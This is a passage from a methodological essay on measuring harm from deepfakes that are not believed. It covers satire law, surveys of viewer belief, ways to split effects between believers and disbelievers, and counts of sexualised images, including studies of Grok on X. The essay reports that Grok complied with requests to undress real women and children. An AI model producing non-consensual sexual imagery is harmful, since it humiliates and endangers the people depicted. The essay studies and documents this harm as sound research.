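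The dead feel no distress, so researchers can measure harm only to the living. Williams was sent clips of her father in her messages, which is much worse than knowing that such clips exist. An admirer of King who finds a video tasteless is offended rather than harmed. The line between offense and harm is not always so clear, but researchers can use a questionnaire to ask whether people were close to the person depicted and whether they received repeated unwanted contact.

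Philosophers have long debated whether the dead can be harmed, and a survey can't settle the question. *A Privacy Torts Solution* (2023) proposes an exception in privacy law to protect the memory of the dead, for the sake of both the dead and the living. Researchers could test whether mocking videos lower people's opinion of King, but it would be odd to count a lower opinion as harm to King. If his children lose something as a result, that should be counted as harm to them.

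### Satire and the case for caution

In 1983 the pornographic magazine *Hustler* parodied a series of drinks advertisements in which celebrities talked about their "first time". In the parody the preacher Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse, with a small-print notice at the bottom not to take it seriously. Falwell sued. The jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could reasonably take the parody as a description of actual facts, but it awarded him $200,000 for the intentional infliction of emotional distress, in effect finding that the parody had harmed him without being believed. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award in *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988).

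The Court did not dispute that Falwell was upset, but it held that a public figure cannot recover for distress caused by such a publication without showing that it contained a false statement of fact, made with knowledge that it was false or with reckless disregard for the truth. Political cartoonists often intend to hurt their subjects, and jurors can call anything they dislike "outrageous". If distress were enough for liability, publishers of the most effective satire would face the greatest legal risk.

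Anyone who adds up distress without considering its cause will score a devastating, deserved caricature as more harmful than a feeble one. Officials could then cite the score as a reason to remove the devastating caricature. Counting all distress also hurts victims, because a total that combines a schoolgirl's humiliation with a minister's irritation is easy to dismiss.

Keren-Paz gives the fullest reply, though "somewhat provisionally", arguing that competition between ideas, the usual defence of parody, can be unfair. Sexual humiliation debases a speaker on grounds unrelated to her views and may drive her out of the debate, so her freedom of speech is at stake too. The main example, which predates generative AI, is a 2015 leaflet for a concert in Israel that showed the politician Ayelet Shaked half undressed and wearing an armband that resembled a swastika. Keren-Paz considers the armband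 vile but fair comment on her politics, and the undressing unfair because her sexuality had no bearing on them.

It would be a mistake to build that test of relevance into a measure of harm, because annotators would have to decide which insults a politician deserved, and their answers would probably follow their own politics. An irrelevant insult can also do little harm. Shaked became a minister a few months later, and her spokesperson merely wished the publishers good mental health, so the undressing may have done her little measurable harm, however unfair it was.

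Kirkpatrick exempts caricature on other grounds, arguing that a cartoonist interprets a politician whereas a deepfake simulates one. This distinction is easier to apply, but a drawing and a realistic AI video can make the same joke and hurt equally, so a measure of harm has to count both. A better course is to record the distress in both cases, mark the items that comment on a public matter, and report those items separately. Users of the figures can then decide whether free speech justifies the harm.

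### Legal tests

Legislators have had to decide which effects count as harm, and a study could borrow one of their definitions. The four laws compared in the table all deal with sexual material.

| Law | How real must it look? | Is harm part of the test? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US) | A reasonable person could not distinguish it from an authentic image | For images of adults, the publisher must intend or cause harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational | Criminal provisions in force since May 2025; platforms' removal duties since May 2026 |
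| DEFIANCE Act (US) | The same, but a label does not exempt it | No separate proof of harm | Passed the Senate in January 2026 |
| Directive 2024/1385 (EU) | It must appear that the person is engaged in sexually explicit activities | Sharing it must be likely to cause "serious harm" | In force; member states have until June 2027 to put it into national law |
| Ban on nudification systems (EU) | A realistic depiction of an identifiable person | The test is explicit consent | Applies since 2 December 2026 |

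Under the Take It Down Act, whether an image is "indistinguishable" depends on what a reasonable person could tell from it, so an image can qualify even if everyone who saw it knew it was fake. But the Act judges the image "as a whole", so a defendant could argue that a large caption reading "AI" makes it distinguishable. The DEFIANCE Act, a separate bill, closes that gap. A researcher who adopted the Take It Down test might exclude labelled and crude images, the ones viewers are most likely to disbelieve.

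Both US texts also cover only nudity and sexual conduct, and the directive's rule on manipulated images covers only sexually explicit activities. The bikini pictures of Yukari would probably fall outside all three. A study that used any of them to decide what to count would miss much of what happened on X.

The directive's "serious harm" standard looks closer to what a researcher needs, but it requires only that sharing the material be likely to cause such harm, which a prosecutor can argue without measuring what happened to the victim. National courts must also decide how severe harm has to be to count as serious. Good surveys of victims could help by showing how often severe distress follows. The EU ban avoids this difficulty by using consent as its test, as Benn does. That makes the ban simpler to enforce, but a count of violations doesn't show how bad each one was.

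### What the public thinks

Surveys of public opinion can show which distinctions people recognise, though not whether somebody suffered. In *Violation of my body*, Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 315 people in the United States to imagine that someone had used AI to make a video of them without their knowledge. The researchers varied the maker (a partner or a stranger), the purpose (harm, entertainment or sexual pleasure) and the content (a sexual act, playing a sport or saying something). Each respondent rated three of the 18 resulting scenarios.

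At least 82% of respondents found making the video unacceptable in every scenario with a sexual act. When a partner made a video for entertainment that showed the respondent playing a sport, 32% found it unacceptable. Respondents disliked even sports videos if the maker wanted them for sexual pleasure. They considered sharing worse than making, but were split on seeking such videos out, which a median of about 53% found unacceptable.

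Respondents were asked to assume that they didn't know the video existed, which brings the survey close to Öhman's case. Most people evidently think that a secret sexual deepfake is wrong, and their most common reason for objecting was lack of consent. This gives some support to Benn and Kirkpatrick, but it isn't conclusive, because the scenario didn't guarantee that the video would stay secret, and respondents may have been thinking about what would happen if it didn't.

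Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *‘It's still abuse’*, surveyed 7,231 people in Australia, Britain and the United States and also found strong condemnation, although few respondents knew much about the technology. Respondents judged sexual deepfakes of intimate partners more harshly than those of celebrities, and images for distribution more harshly than images for personal use. Using those judgments to weight harms would be a mistake, because a celebrity may be as distressed as anybody else, and strangers' sympathy is a poor guide to her distress.

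Brigham and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kugler and Pace in which labeling a video as fake reduced the harm people saw in non-sexual deepfakes but not in sexual ones. These are again judgments about imagined harm, but they suggest that researchers shouldn't assume a label has the same effect on all content.

### An inclusion rule

A workable rule is to count an effect as harm without belief if it meets four conditions:

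1. The content is synthetic and shows or imitates an identifiable real person, living or dead.
2. It leaves a particular living person worse off, either for longer than a threshold fixed in advance or by changing what that person or others do.
3. That person is the one depicted, a close relative, or someone who gives something up for fear of the same treatment.
4. The effect would remain if everyone who saw the content knew it was fake.

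The fourth condition decides most cases. Yukari's shame meets it. Losing a job meets it if the employer knew the picture was fake and found it embarrassing to keep her on, but not if he acted only because he thought the picture was real. Forced denials meet it if the person would have had to respond even to content nobody believed, as in the story about the pigs. A modern AI version of the Falwell parody could meet all four conditions, and it would be marked as public comment.

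Researchers should report violations of consent beside the harm figures without adding the two together. They can count the people whose likeness was used in sexual content without permission, including those who never found out. This count will usually be too low because researchers can't count images that stay on a private computer.

The rule leaves out bystanders' passing disgust, the standing of the dead, and images of people who do not exist, even if those images may affect real children. It also misses most of what concerns Mahr and Öhman, because it counts the subordination of women as a group only where a particular woman is worse off. If a million people secretly made sexual deepfakes of their colleagues and this never affected how anyone felt or behaved, the harm total would be zero. Anyone who finds that absurd probably cares more about the consent column and should report it first.

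## Checking whether the audience believed the content

Suppose a fake nude of a town councillor goes round her office and her colleagues turn cold towards her. This is harm without belief only if they knew the picture was fake, and their coldness doesn't show whether they did. A researcher has to find out what they believed, and the obvious methods often fail.

### What to ask viewers

The basic question measures perceived fakeness, which is how strongly a viewer thinks an item is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a fabricated confession and asked "Do you think the video is a deepfake?" The seven answers ran from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with "impossible to say" at the midpoint. The midpoint lets people who have no idea say so. With only yes and no as options,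 they would have to guess, and the researcher would count their guesses as beliefs.

A survey needs a separate question about whether the depicted event happened, because someone may think a clip of a politician taking a bribe is fake and still be sure that he takes bribes. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan asked directly, "Did the event shown in the image above actually take place?" Small changes in wording can make the answers unusable. Clark and Lewandowsky also asked whether their video showed "what actually happened", but had to disregard the results because some respondents objected that a man describing an event is not the event, and others answered about the sound effects that masked the confession in the control version.

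In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) instead asked whether a video had been "digitally altered", with the options yes, no and don't know. This suited their educational video, but a beauty filter is also a digital alteration. For sexual images, it is worth also asking whether the picture shows what the person's body really looks like, because viewers, like makers, may think it does.

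Viewers' trust in the information in a video can change without affecting whether they think the video is real. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) introduced the woman in a fake video either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Viewers found the doctor's information more reliable, but were no less likely to think that the video was a deepfake.

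It is usually best to ask viewers first what they think of the depicted person, then whether the event happened, and only then whether the item is fake, because a question about fakes makes people look for them. For example, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023), now of mainly historical interest, showed people five clips of Tom Cruise. Of the viewers who saw one deepfake among the clips without a warning, 32.9% reported something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of those who saw only real clips. When the researchers told viewers that at least one clip was fake, nearly half picked out more than one.

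Either order can affect the answers. Someone who has just rated the councillor harshly may not want to admit that they thought the picture was fake. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2023) analyses a similar dilemma in a Kenyan study of how voters respond to campaign speeches about land. Asking people beforehand whether their land rights were secure could make them think about land, but if the question came afterwards, the speech could change their answers. The Kenyan researchers randomised who got the question first. People have to see a picture before they can say whether it is fake, but researchers can still randomise whether they answer that question before or after rating the person. If the ratings differ between the two orders, the question is affecting them.

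### Knowing, suspecting and not caring

The survey in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) asks people whether they have seen a post that they "knew or suspected" involved AI. This wording works for finding people who have seen such posts, but it combines knowing with suspecting, and the difference matters here. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, uses "realize" in the headline and "suspect" in the opening lines. An employer who only suspects that a picture is fake still thinks it might be real and may act on that possibility, so the resulting harm depends partly on belief.

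On the seven-point scale, a reasonable rule is to treat scores of +2 and +3 as knowing, +1 as suspecting, 0 as undecided and negative scores as believing. These cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, so researchers should fix them before seeing the data and report the suspecting and undecided groups separately.

Failing to notice that something is fake is also different from believing it. In *AI-Generated Content Disclosure and Prolonged Short-Video Engagement*, only 17.3% of viewers in a pretest identified a TikTok clip as AI-generated. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove that viewers who saw the clip without a label believed the reporter was a real person. Many viewers may never have considered the question.

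People who don't care whether an image is real can be anywhere on the belief scale. *Subjective Responses of Gynephilic Men and Women*, which studies real and artificial nudes, notes that how real such images seem depends partly on whether viewers are willing to suspend disbelief. A man can be certain that a nude of his colleague is synthetic and enjoy it or pass it on just as he would a real one.

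*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 experiment in which an "AI-Generated" label reduced belief in a post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations but reduced people's stated willingness to share the post by only 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some people who were still willing to share the post may not have cared whether the image was real, while others may have wanted to mock or debunk it. A direct question, such as "Does it matter to you whether this is real?", would help distinguish the two groups.

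### How often people spot a fake or heed a label

Without help, people are poor at telling synthetic content from real content. In *Perceived authenticity drives gaze behavior when watching AI-generated videos of physical scenes*, a 2026 study, 40 people told AI-generated videos from real ones with 66.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. In *When fakes feel real*, also from 2026, younger and older adults both rated deepfake images as more real than real ones, and the effect was stronger in older adults. A fake that seems obvious to a researcher may therefore still have convinced its audience.

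A clear warning helps, but it doesn't convince everybody. Clark and Lewandowsky told some participants that the video they were about to see "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In three experiments between 2022 and 2024, between 60% and 82% of those who then saw the deepfake said that it was fake. Fewer than half of these people gave the warning as a reason, and most pointed to something in the video, such as visual defects. Since generators now leave fewer defects, the same warning might convince fewer people today.

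In April 2025 Pawelczyk and colleagues tested labels on mock Instagram posts, which is closer to ordinary use. An "AI-generated" label lowered belief that the event had happened by only about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect could be even smaller outside the laboratory. Spearing and colleagues showed their warning alone on screen for at least five seconds, and they note that real warnings are often subtle and may go unnoticed. They also suspect that asking directly about deepfakes leads participants to guess the expected answer, which would make recognition look better than it is.

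Older work was more encouraging. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024) labelled real and fake videos of President Biden and later tested what people remembered. Participants correctly recalled 93.8% of the deepfakes and 84.2% of the real videos. But this largely tested memory for the labels, which people can remember without believing.

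Viewers can believe a label that is wrong. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), when a label misstated where a face came from, viewers' responses matched the label more closely than the face's actual origin.

### When nobody can be asked

For a case like Julie Yukari's, the audience scattered long ago, so researchers have to infer belief from what surrounded the images.

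A visible prompt, such as the request to undress Yukari, is the best evidence. It covers only people who saw the thread and read it, so views of the thread and views of copies need separate counts. If the thread had 40,000 viewers and copies without the prompt had another 10,000, and everyone in the thread read the request, then at most 20% of the audience believed the picture. (The numbers are invented.)

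Platform labels are much weaker evidence. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026. Searching for keywords such as "war" and "trump", they identified 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which had a platform label. They also uploaded AI-generated files, and the platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a picture is real, but viewers may still take it as a sign that it is. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that people who had seen labels on some images became slightly more inclined to believe unlabelled ones, by about 0.02 on the same scale from 0 to 1.

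Even if a post had an AI label, viewers may not have seen it. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and 18% of those on YouTube appeared only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open.

Visible watermarks have a similar weakness. Of 141 posts that the auditors judged to be AI-generated or 3D-rendered, 31 had a visible marking in the picture, and in 14 of those it was only a small Gemini sign in the corner. Viewers may not recognise the sign, and anyone can crop it out. Invisible watermarks and metadata are no evidence of what viewers believed, because viewers can't see them.

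A site that advertises fake nudes presents its images to visitors as fake. However, an uploader could post a stolen real photograph there under the same heading, and the heading doesn't stay with a file that is copied elsewhere.

Comments are the only proxy in which viewers respond in their own words, but few viewers comment, and those who do may write "fake" out of loyalty or "is this real?" as a joke. People also call genuine material fake. Ching and colleagues cite a study of Twitter posts about the war in Ukraine in which the most frequent deepfake-related misinformation was the claim that real media were deepfakes. Comments can show that some people believed a picture, but the proportion of commenters who call it fake is not an estimate of the proportion of viewers who thought it was fake.

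### Splitting the effect

Once researchers have an estimate of belief, they can divide the harm. If p is the share of viewers who believe the content, e₁ the average effect on believers and e₂ the average effect on everyone else, the total effect is

E = p × e₁ + (1 − p) × e₂

In an invented example, viewers of the councillor's picture rate her on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Viewers | Share | Average drop in rating | Contribution to the total |
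|---|---|---|---|
| Believe the picture | 10% | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| Do not believe it | 90% | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| All | 100% | 0.65 | 0.65 |

People who were not deceived account for 0.45 points of the 0.65-point average drop, or 69%, although each reacted only a quarter as strongly as a believer. If every believer learned that the picture was fake and then reacted like everyone else, the average drop would still be 0.5 points.

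The result depends heavily on people answering honestly. Suppose a quarter of the 90% privately thought the picture was real and lowered their rating by 2.0, while the others in that group didn't change theirs. The average drop in the group would still be 0.5, but all of the harm would come from belief.

### Believers and disbelievers are different people

Even honest answers about belief can mislead, because researchers measure belief after people have seen the content and do not randomly assign who believes it. In Tenhundfeld and colleagues' experiment, Republicans and people who disliked Biden were better at telling his real videos from the fakes. Prior opinion can therefore affect both belief and the rating.

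Imagine a fake that changes nobody's opinion of the councillor. Of 100 viewers, 50 already rate her 6 and 50 rate her 3. Five of her admirers believe the picture, and so do 15 of her critics, who are more willing to think badly of her. The 20 believers then give her an average of 3.75 and the 80 others an average of 4.69. A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that believing the picture lowered her rating by almost a point, when it had no effect. A change of opinion can also lead to belief, if people who have turned against her justify it by deciding that the picture is real.

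This objection applies to Clark and Lewandowsky's finding that a fake confession influenced even viewers who called it fake, because they compared a self-selected part of one group with the whole of another.

The remedy is to let chance decide who gets a warning, and to include a group that never sees the content. Suppose that half of the unwarned viewers believe the picture and that their group rates the councillor 1.25 points lower than people who never saw it. In the warned group 10% believe it, and the drop is 0.65. The warning has reduced belief by 40 percentage points and the drop by 0.60, so belief adds

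0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5 points

for each person who holds it. Taking away the believers' extra share in the warned group leaves 0.65 − 0.10 × 1.5 = 0.50, the effect without belief. The researcher has compared only whole groups and has not had to sort anybody by belief.

This calculation assumes that belief adds about the same amount of harm for everyone, and that the warning works only by changing belief. The second assumption can fail. When Clark and Lewandowsky warned people only that deepfakes exist, ratings of the man's guilt fell even though people didn't think the video was any more likely to be fake. Perhaps the warning made them more careful about judging anyone from a video. If a warning does this, the calculation overstates how much of the harm comes from belief.

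Researchers should report bounds as well as a single figure. On a scale from 1 to 7, nobody's rating can fall by more than six points, so if 10% of viewers believe the picture, they can account for at most 0.60 of the average fall of 0.65, and the other viewers must account for at least 0.05. If the believers didn't react at all, the others account for the full 0.65. Assuming that believers react at least as strongly as other viewers lowers this upper bound to 0.585. If 11% of viewers believe the picture, the lower bound falls to zero.

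Blackwell and colleagues recommend varying such assumptions step by step to see when a conclusion fails, and researchers can do the same with the share of dishonest answers. If 10% of the self-declared disbelievers in the table had secretly believed the picture and lowered their ratings by 2.0, harm without belief would fall from 69% of the total to 42%, and if 25% had done so, it would fall to zero.

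## Counting the images and the people in them

Once researchers have some idea of what the audience believed, they need to find out how much content there was and how many people it showed. The count depends on the unit, and there are at least four for synthetic images: requests made, images generated, people depicted, and views.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot six times for a sexual picture of the same colleague, gets five, and posts them where 200 people look at all of them. That makes six requests, five images, one depicted person and 1,000 views. Counting requests suits someone testing a tool's safeguards, and counting images suits a moderator who has to remove them. Distress happens to people, so the depicted person is the natural unit for measuring it. Views matter more for reputation, because people who never see or hear of a picture can't think less of anyone for it.

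### How the unit changes the ranking

Han, Li and colleagues, in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024), found 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people on the site MrDeepFakes in November 2023, with more than 1.5 billion total views. French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people on a similar site, CFake, according to Malwarebytes' *deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026). The American Sunlight Project's *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress* reports over 35,000 items showing 26 American legislators. For schools, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, in *It Takes a Forum* (2026), report at least 600 victims since 2023, with incidents at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries. The table compares these figures with the best-known estimate for Grok, explained below.

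| Case | Items | People depicted | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok on X, 11 days | 3 million | Unknown | Unknown |
| CFake | 307,000 | 14,000 | 4 million a month |
| MrDeepFakes, to November 2023 | 43,000 | 3,800 | 1.5 billion in total |
| Members of the US Congress | 35,000 | 26 | Unknown |
| Schools since 2023 | Unknown | At least 600 | Unknown |

Grok has by far the most items. CFake has the largest known number of people, and the schools move well ahead of Congress on that measure. MrDeepFakes probably has the most views, since CFake would need about 31 years at four million a month to reach its 1.5 billion, although a view of a site and a view of a video may not be equivalent. The average member of Congress in the fourth row appears in about 1,350 items, compared with 22 for the average person on CFake. The rows may overlap, so adding them up could count some items or people twice.

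Other sources count different units. The OECD's incident monitor covers the whole Grok episode in one entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), and so counts it as a single incident. Medeiros and colleagues also mention more than 30,000 reports in 2025 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse, about people trying to generate child sexual abuse material. Because these are reports of attempts, their total doesn't measure the number of images or of children in them.

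Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), counted the tools instead of the images. They found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes, which had been downloaded just under 15 million times. Of more than 2,000 models they examined closely, 96% targeted women. Anyone who has downloaded a model can make as many images as they like on their own computer, and no count of public images will include them.

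### Three million images in eleven days

At the end of December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users edit posted images with Grok in one click. X restricted it to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on undressing people on 14 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that from 29 December to 8 January Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images (190 a minute), including 23,000 of children.

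The researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had made. An AI tool classified 12,995 of them as sexualised. An AI-assisted search followed by manual review found 101 sexualised images of people who were clearly under 18. Scaling up takes one line:

T = N × k ÷ n

where N is the number of images Grok made, n is the sample size and k is the number of sexualised images in the sample. With N at 4.6 million, T comes to 2,988,850. The published figure is 3,002,712, which implies that the researchers used an unrounded N of about 4.62 million, and the figure for children implies the same. Eleven days contain 15,840 minutes, so the rate of 190 a minute is right too. For the images of children, the estimate works out at one every 41 seconds.

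With a random sample this large, chance matters little for the main figure. The usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the sexualised share, 0.65. This gives 0.66 percentage points, or about 31,000 images either way. The estimate for children rests on only 101 images, so its margin is proportionally much wider, from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. It may also be low for another reason, because a reviewer who has to be sure that somebody is under 18 will leave out many teenagers.

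The classifier is a bigger source of error. The Center for Countering Digital Hate gives its accuracy as an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged images that are sexualised, with recall, the share of sexualised images that the tool flags. The true number is the flagged number multiplied by precision and divided by recall. If precision and recall are equal, the false alarms and misses cancel out and 3 million is right. But a tool with perfect recall and 90.5% precision would also have an F1 of 95%, and the true figure would then be 2.7 million. With perfect precision and 90.5% recall, it would be 3.3 million. The uncertainty from the classifier could therefore be ten times the sampling error.

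The definition matters more than either error. An image counted as sexualised if it was photorealistic and showed sexual fluids, a person in a sexual position, angle or situation, or a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. Julie Yukari's bikini pictures meet this definition, and so would a bikini picture that a woman had asked Grok to make of herself. The researchers had neither the prompts nor the original photographs, so they say they can't tell how many images were made without consent, were already sexualised before Grok edited them, or came from a text prompt alone.

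So the estimate is not a count of sexual deepfakes, which require a real person and a lack of consent, though many people have read it as one. The OECD entry's title includes "non-consensual", although the study it draws on did not assess consent.

A newspaper's estimate shows how much depends on such choices. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that The New York Times used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January, and checked a selection by hand. At least 41% of the 525,000 were sexualised images of women. Applying that share to the 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days gives an estimate of 1.8 million.

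The two estimates differ by 1.2 million, which sampling error can't explain. The newspaper left out men, which explains part of the gap, and called its figure conservative. Both estimates still show a surge from the 311,762 images of all kinds that Grok made in the nine days before Elon Musk, who owns X, posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

The number of images made also differs from the number that people can still see. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even when a post was gone, people could still open its image at its direct address.

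### A count that kept the requests

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a study from Delft University of Technology, uses the conversation as its unit, meaning the earlier post, the user's request and Grok's reply. This suits the study of disbelieved content better, because it keeps the picture together with the request that shows it is synthetic. X had turned down the researchers' application for access to its data, so they used ten accounts that opened Grok's public replies page at random times between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and saved the most recent conversations, usually about twenty at a time.

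| Stage | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Collected | 2,039,067 |
| Grok generated an image | 51,477 |
| Images still retrievable | 50,041 |
| Flagged by an AI model | 2,643 |
| Confirmed by a person | 1,526 |
| Confirmed, without first-person requests | 1,469 |

A conversation was flagged only if it contained an explicit request for intimate imagery of a real person and a reply from Grok that complied. The 1,526 confirmed cases are 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations that the researchers could analyse, and the 1,469 are 2.94%. Both figures exclude conversations whose images had disappeared. If people or moderators deleted sexual images faster than other images, the true share was higher.

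Three of the researchers checked the model by independently judging 200 conversations, half flagged and half not. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.725 on whether the user had asked for such imagery and 0.736 on whether Grok had complied. That is substantial agreement, but they still disagreed about whether some pictures showed a real person, whether the original and the result showed the same person, and what counts as intimate.

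Measured against the majority verdict, the model's recall was above 98% on both questions, and Fontana and colleagues infer that it probably missed few cases. This may be too optimistic, because half of the test sample was flagged, while about 95% of the full data was unflagged. Each unflagged conversation in the test represented about 474 in the full data. With at most 100 or so positives in the sample, recall of 98.5% is consistent with a single missed case. If the model missed one in every 100 unflagged conversations, it missed about 474, and the share would rise from 3.05% to about 4%. One case is too few to establish that rate, and the real number could be much smaller or larger. Reading another thousand or so unflagged conversations, most of which would be harmless, would be a better check.

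False alarms were a more visible problem. One annotator reviewed all 2,643 flagged conversations and rejected 42% of them. The researchers used a single annotator so that fewer people would have to see disturbing material, but the final count therefore depends on one person's idea of what is intimate. Having a second person judge a couple of hundred randomly chosen conversations would have shown how much the total depends on the annotator, with little added exposure to the material.

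Nobody could verify consent, so the annotator sorted requests by wording. In 57 requests, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, and in the other 1,469 they referred to somebody else. This is reasonable evidence that most of the images were non-consensual, though some users may have had permission to use another person's picture, and others may have falsely claimed to be the person in a stolen photograph.

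The requests came from 839 users, about 4.2% of everyone who had asked Grok for an image. Most appear only once, but 170 repeat requesters account for 56.2% of the cases, and the nine most active account for 20.3%, or about 34 cases each. The real concentration may be greater, because the data are a sample and a user who appears once may have made many other requests. A count of cases alone would not show this concentration, which matters for enforcement because suspending nine accounts is much easier than suspending 839.

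Most of the conversations (85.9%) targeted one person. The researchers used a model to describe each target and coded 80.9% of the entries as feminine-presenting, a judgement on which human annotators almost always agreed. The model classified 25.1% of the entries as content creators, 23.9% as celebrities and 22.7% as private individuals. These shares are much less reliable, because the model's accuracy on public roles was only 52% and the human annotators' kappa was 0.441. Fontana and colleagues treat the share of private individuals as conservative, since the model may have put some of them in other categories. But it may equally have classified some minor performers as private individuals, so the share could be too high or too low.

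The six role categories add up to 1,822 entries, but not 1,822 different people, because someone whom users targeted in 20 conversations, such as Donald Trump, accounts for 20 entries. Researchers can merge repeated entries for celebrities because the model can name them. To do the same for an unnamed woman, they would have to run face recognition on her pictures, and she would have good reason to resent that.

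### Why 65% and 3% do not measure a decline

The two studies' figures, 65% for January and 3% for March, don't measure how much the sexualised share of Grok's images changed between those months. X's restrictions may well have reduced that share.

The two figures have different numerators. The January figure includes swimsuit pictures of women who don't exist, while the March figure counts only cases with both a real person and an explicit request. The denominators also differ, because one is images and the other is conversations, which can contain several images. The Delft data start more than a month after X's restrictions, with no earlier period for comparison, and Fontana and colleagues say they can't tell whether the problem grew or shrank.

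The Delft study can't produce a total like the 3 million because its accounts sampled a stream of unknown size. In principle, somebody could apply the January definition to the Delft images, which would at least give two shares of the same thing. The Delft definition can't be applied to the January data, which contain no requests.

### Counting by person

In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) counted people by taking the names of 5,872 members of the national parliaments of the EU's 27 countries and searching for each on 160 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked celebrity pictures or voyeuristic photographs. The searches, in July 2026, used Google's index, so nobody had to visit the sites or download anything. The searches found 138 women and nine men "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography.

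Shultz puts this at one woman in 14 and one man in 500. The second figure looks loosely rounded. If 138 women are one in 14, the list contains about 1,930 women and 3,940 men, so nine men are about one in 440.

The headline result is that women are 33 times more likely to be exposed, after adjustment for age, migration background, prominence, political orientation and national law. Strictly speaking, 33 is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the number of exposed members divided by the number of unexposed ones. For women they are about 138 to 1,794 and for men 9 to 3,931, which gives

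(138 ÷ 1,794) ÷ (9 ÷ 3,931) ≈ 34

before any adjustment. The adjustment thus changes very little, and women's exposure is not a by-product of, say, their age. With only nine men, though, the ratio is imprecise. A rough 95% interval for the unadjusted figure runs from 17 to 66. Even the bottom of that range is an enormous difference.

Counting the people exposed takes more care because not every entry led to a deepfake that anyone could retrieve, as Wannenmacher (2026) notes in *Deepfake-Seiten erfassen 147 nationale Abgeordnete in der EU*. Rochel (2026) reports in *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes* that the search found actual fake images or videos in 38 cases. The rest were traces of removed material or "gateway" pages, which put a politician's portrait and biography next to a link to a nudify app. A measure of risk should include gateway pages because they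 encourage visitors to make deepfakes, but they do not show that anyone made one.

A follow-up on the European Parliament shows the same gap. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched for all 720 members on 200 sites and found 46 women, about one in six of the women, and four men. Only eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual imagery of them online at the time, or about one woman in 35. For 37 members, the search index held a record whose content was gone or may never have existed, since some sites use politicians' names to attract searches. The categories overlap, so adding them up would give 104 exposures for 50 people.

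Matching by name can also produce false hits. Shultz tested the method on 100 invented names and got hits for seven, which happened to belong to real adult performers. The audit treats these as an exception, but 7% is higher than the 2.5% of parliamentarians who had a hit. The count is therefore reliable only if someone checked that each hit concerned the politician. Any false hits that slipped through would probably inflate the figure for women most.

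The audit misses people as well. It covers only listed sites that Google indexes, which excludes private chats. It also describes a single moment. Shortly before publication, New York prosecutors seized eight domains, which ended the exposure of 19 members. The method works only for people whose names are known in advance and rare enough to search for, so nobody could repeat it for schoolgirls.

In a preliminary study of about 2,200 politicians in eight democracies and about two dozen sites, Shultz found that politicians were less likely to appear if their country had a specific law against such material. In the larger audit, countries with such laws did not have lower exposure. The earlier result may have depended on which eight countries were included. Even in the larger audit, comparing countries can't show what would have happened in Italy without its law.

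### What would have happened anyway

Answering that kind of question requires an estimate of how much would have appeared if nothing had changed. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) made this estimate for two events in 2025, the US House of Representatives passing the Take It Down Act on 28 April and MrDeepFakes shutting down on 5 May. They followed three other sites for 48 weeks: the anonymous message board 4chan and two that they call Website A and Website B to avoid advertising them.

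A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because the sites were growing anyway. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore used a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of other sections of the same site, in this case sections for other kinds of pornography. The weights are chosen so that the average tracks the deepfake section as closely as possible before the event. Afterwards, the effect in week t is the gap

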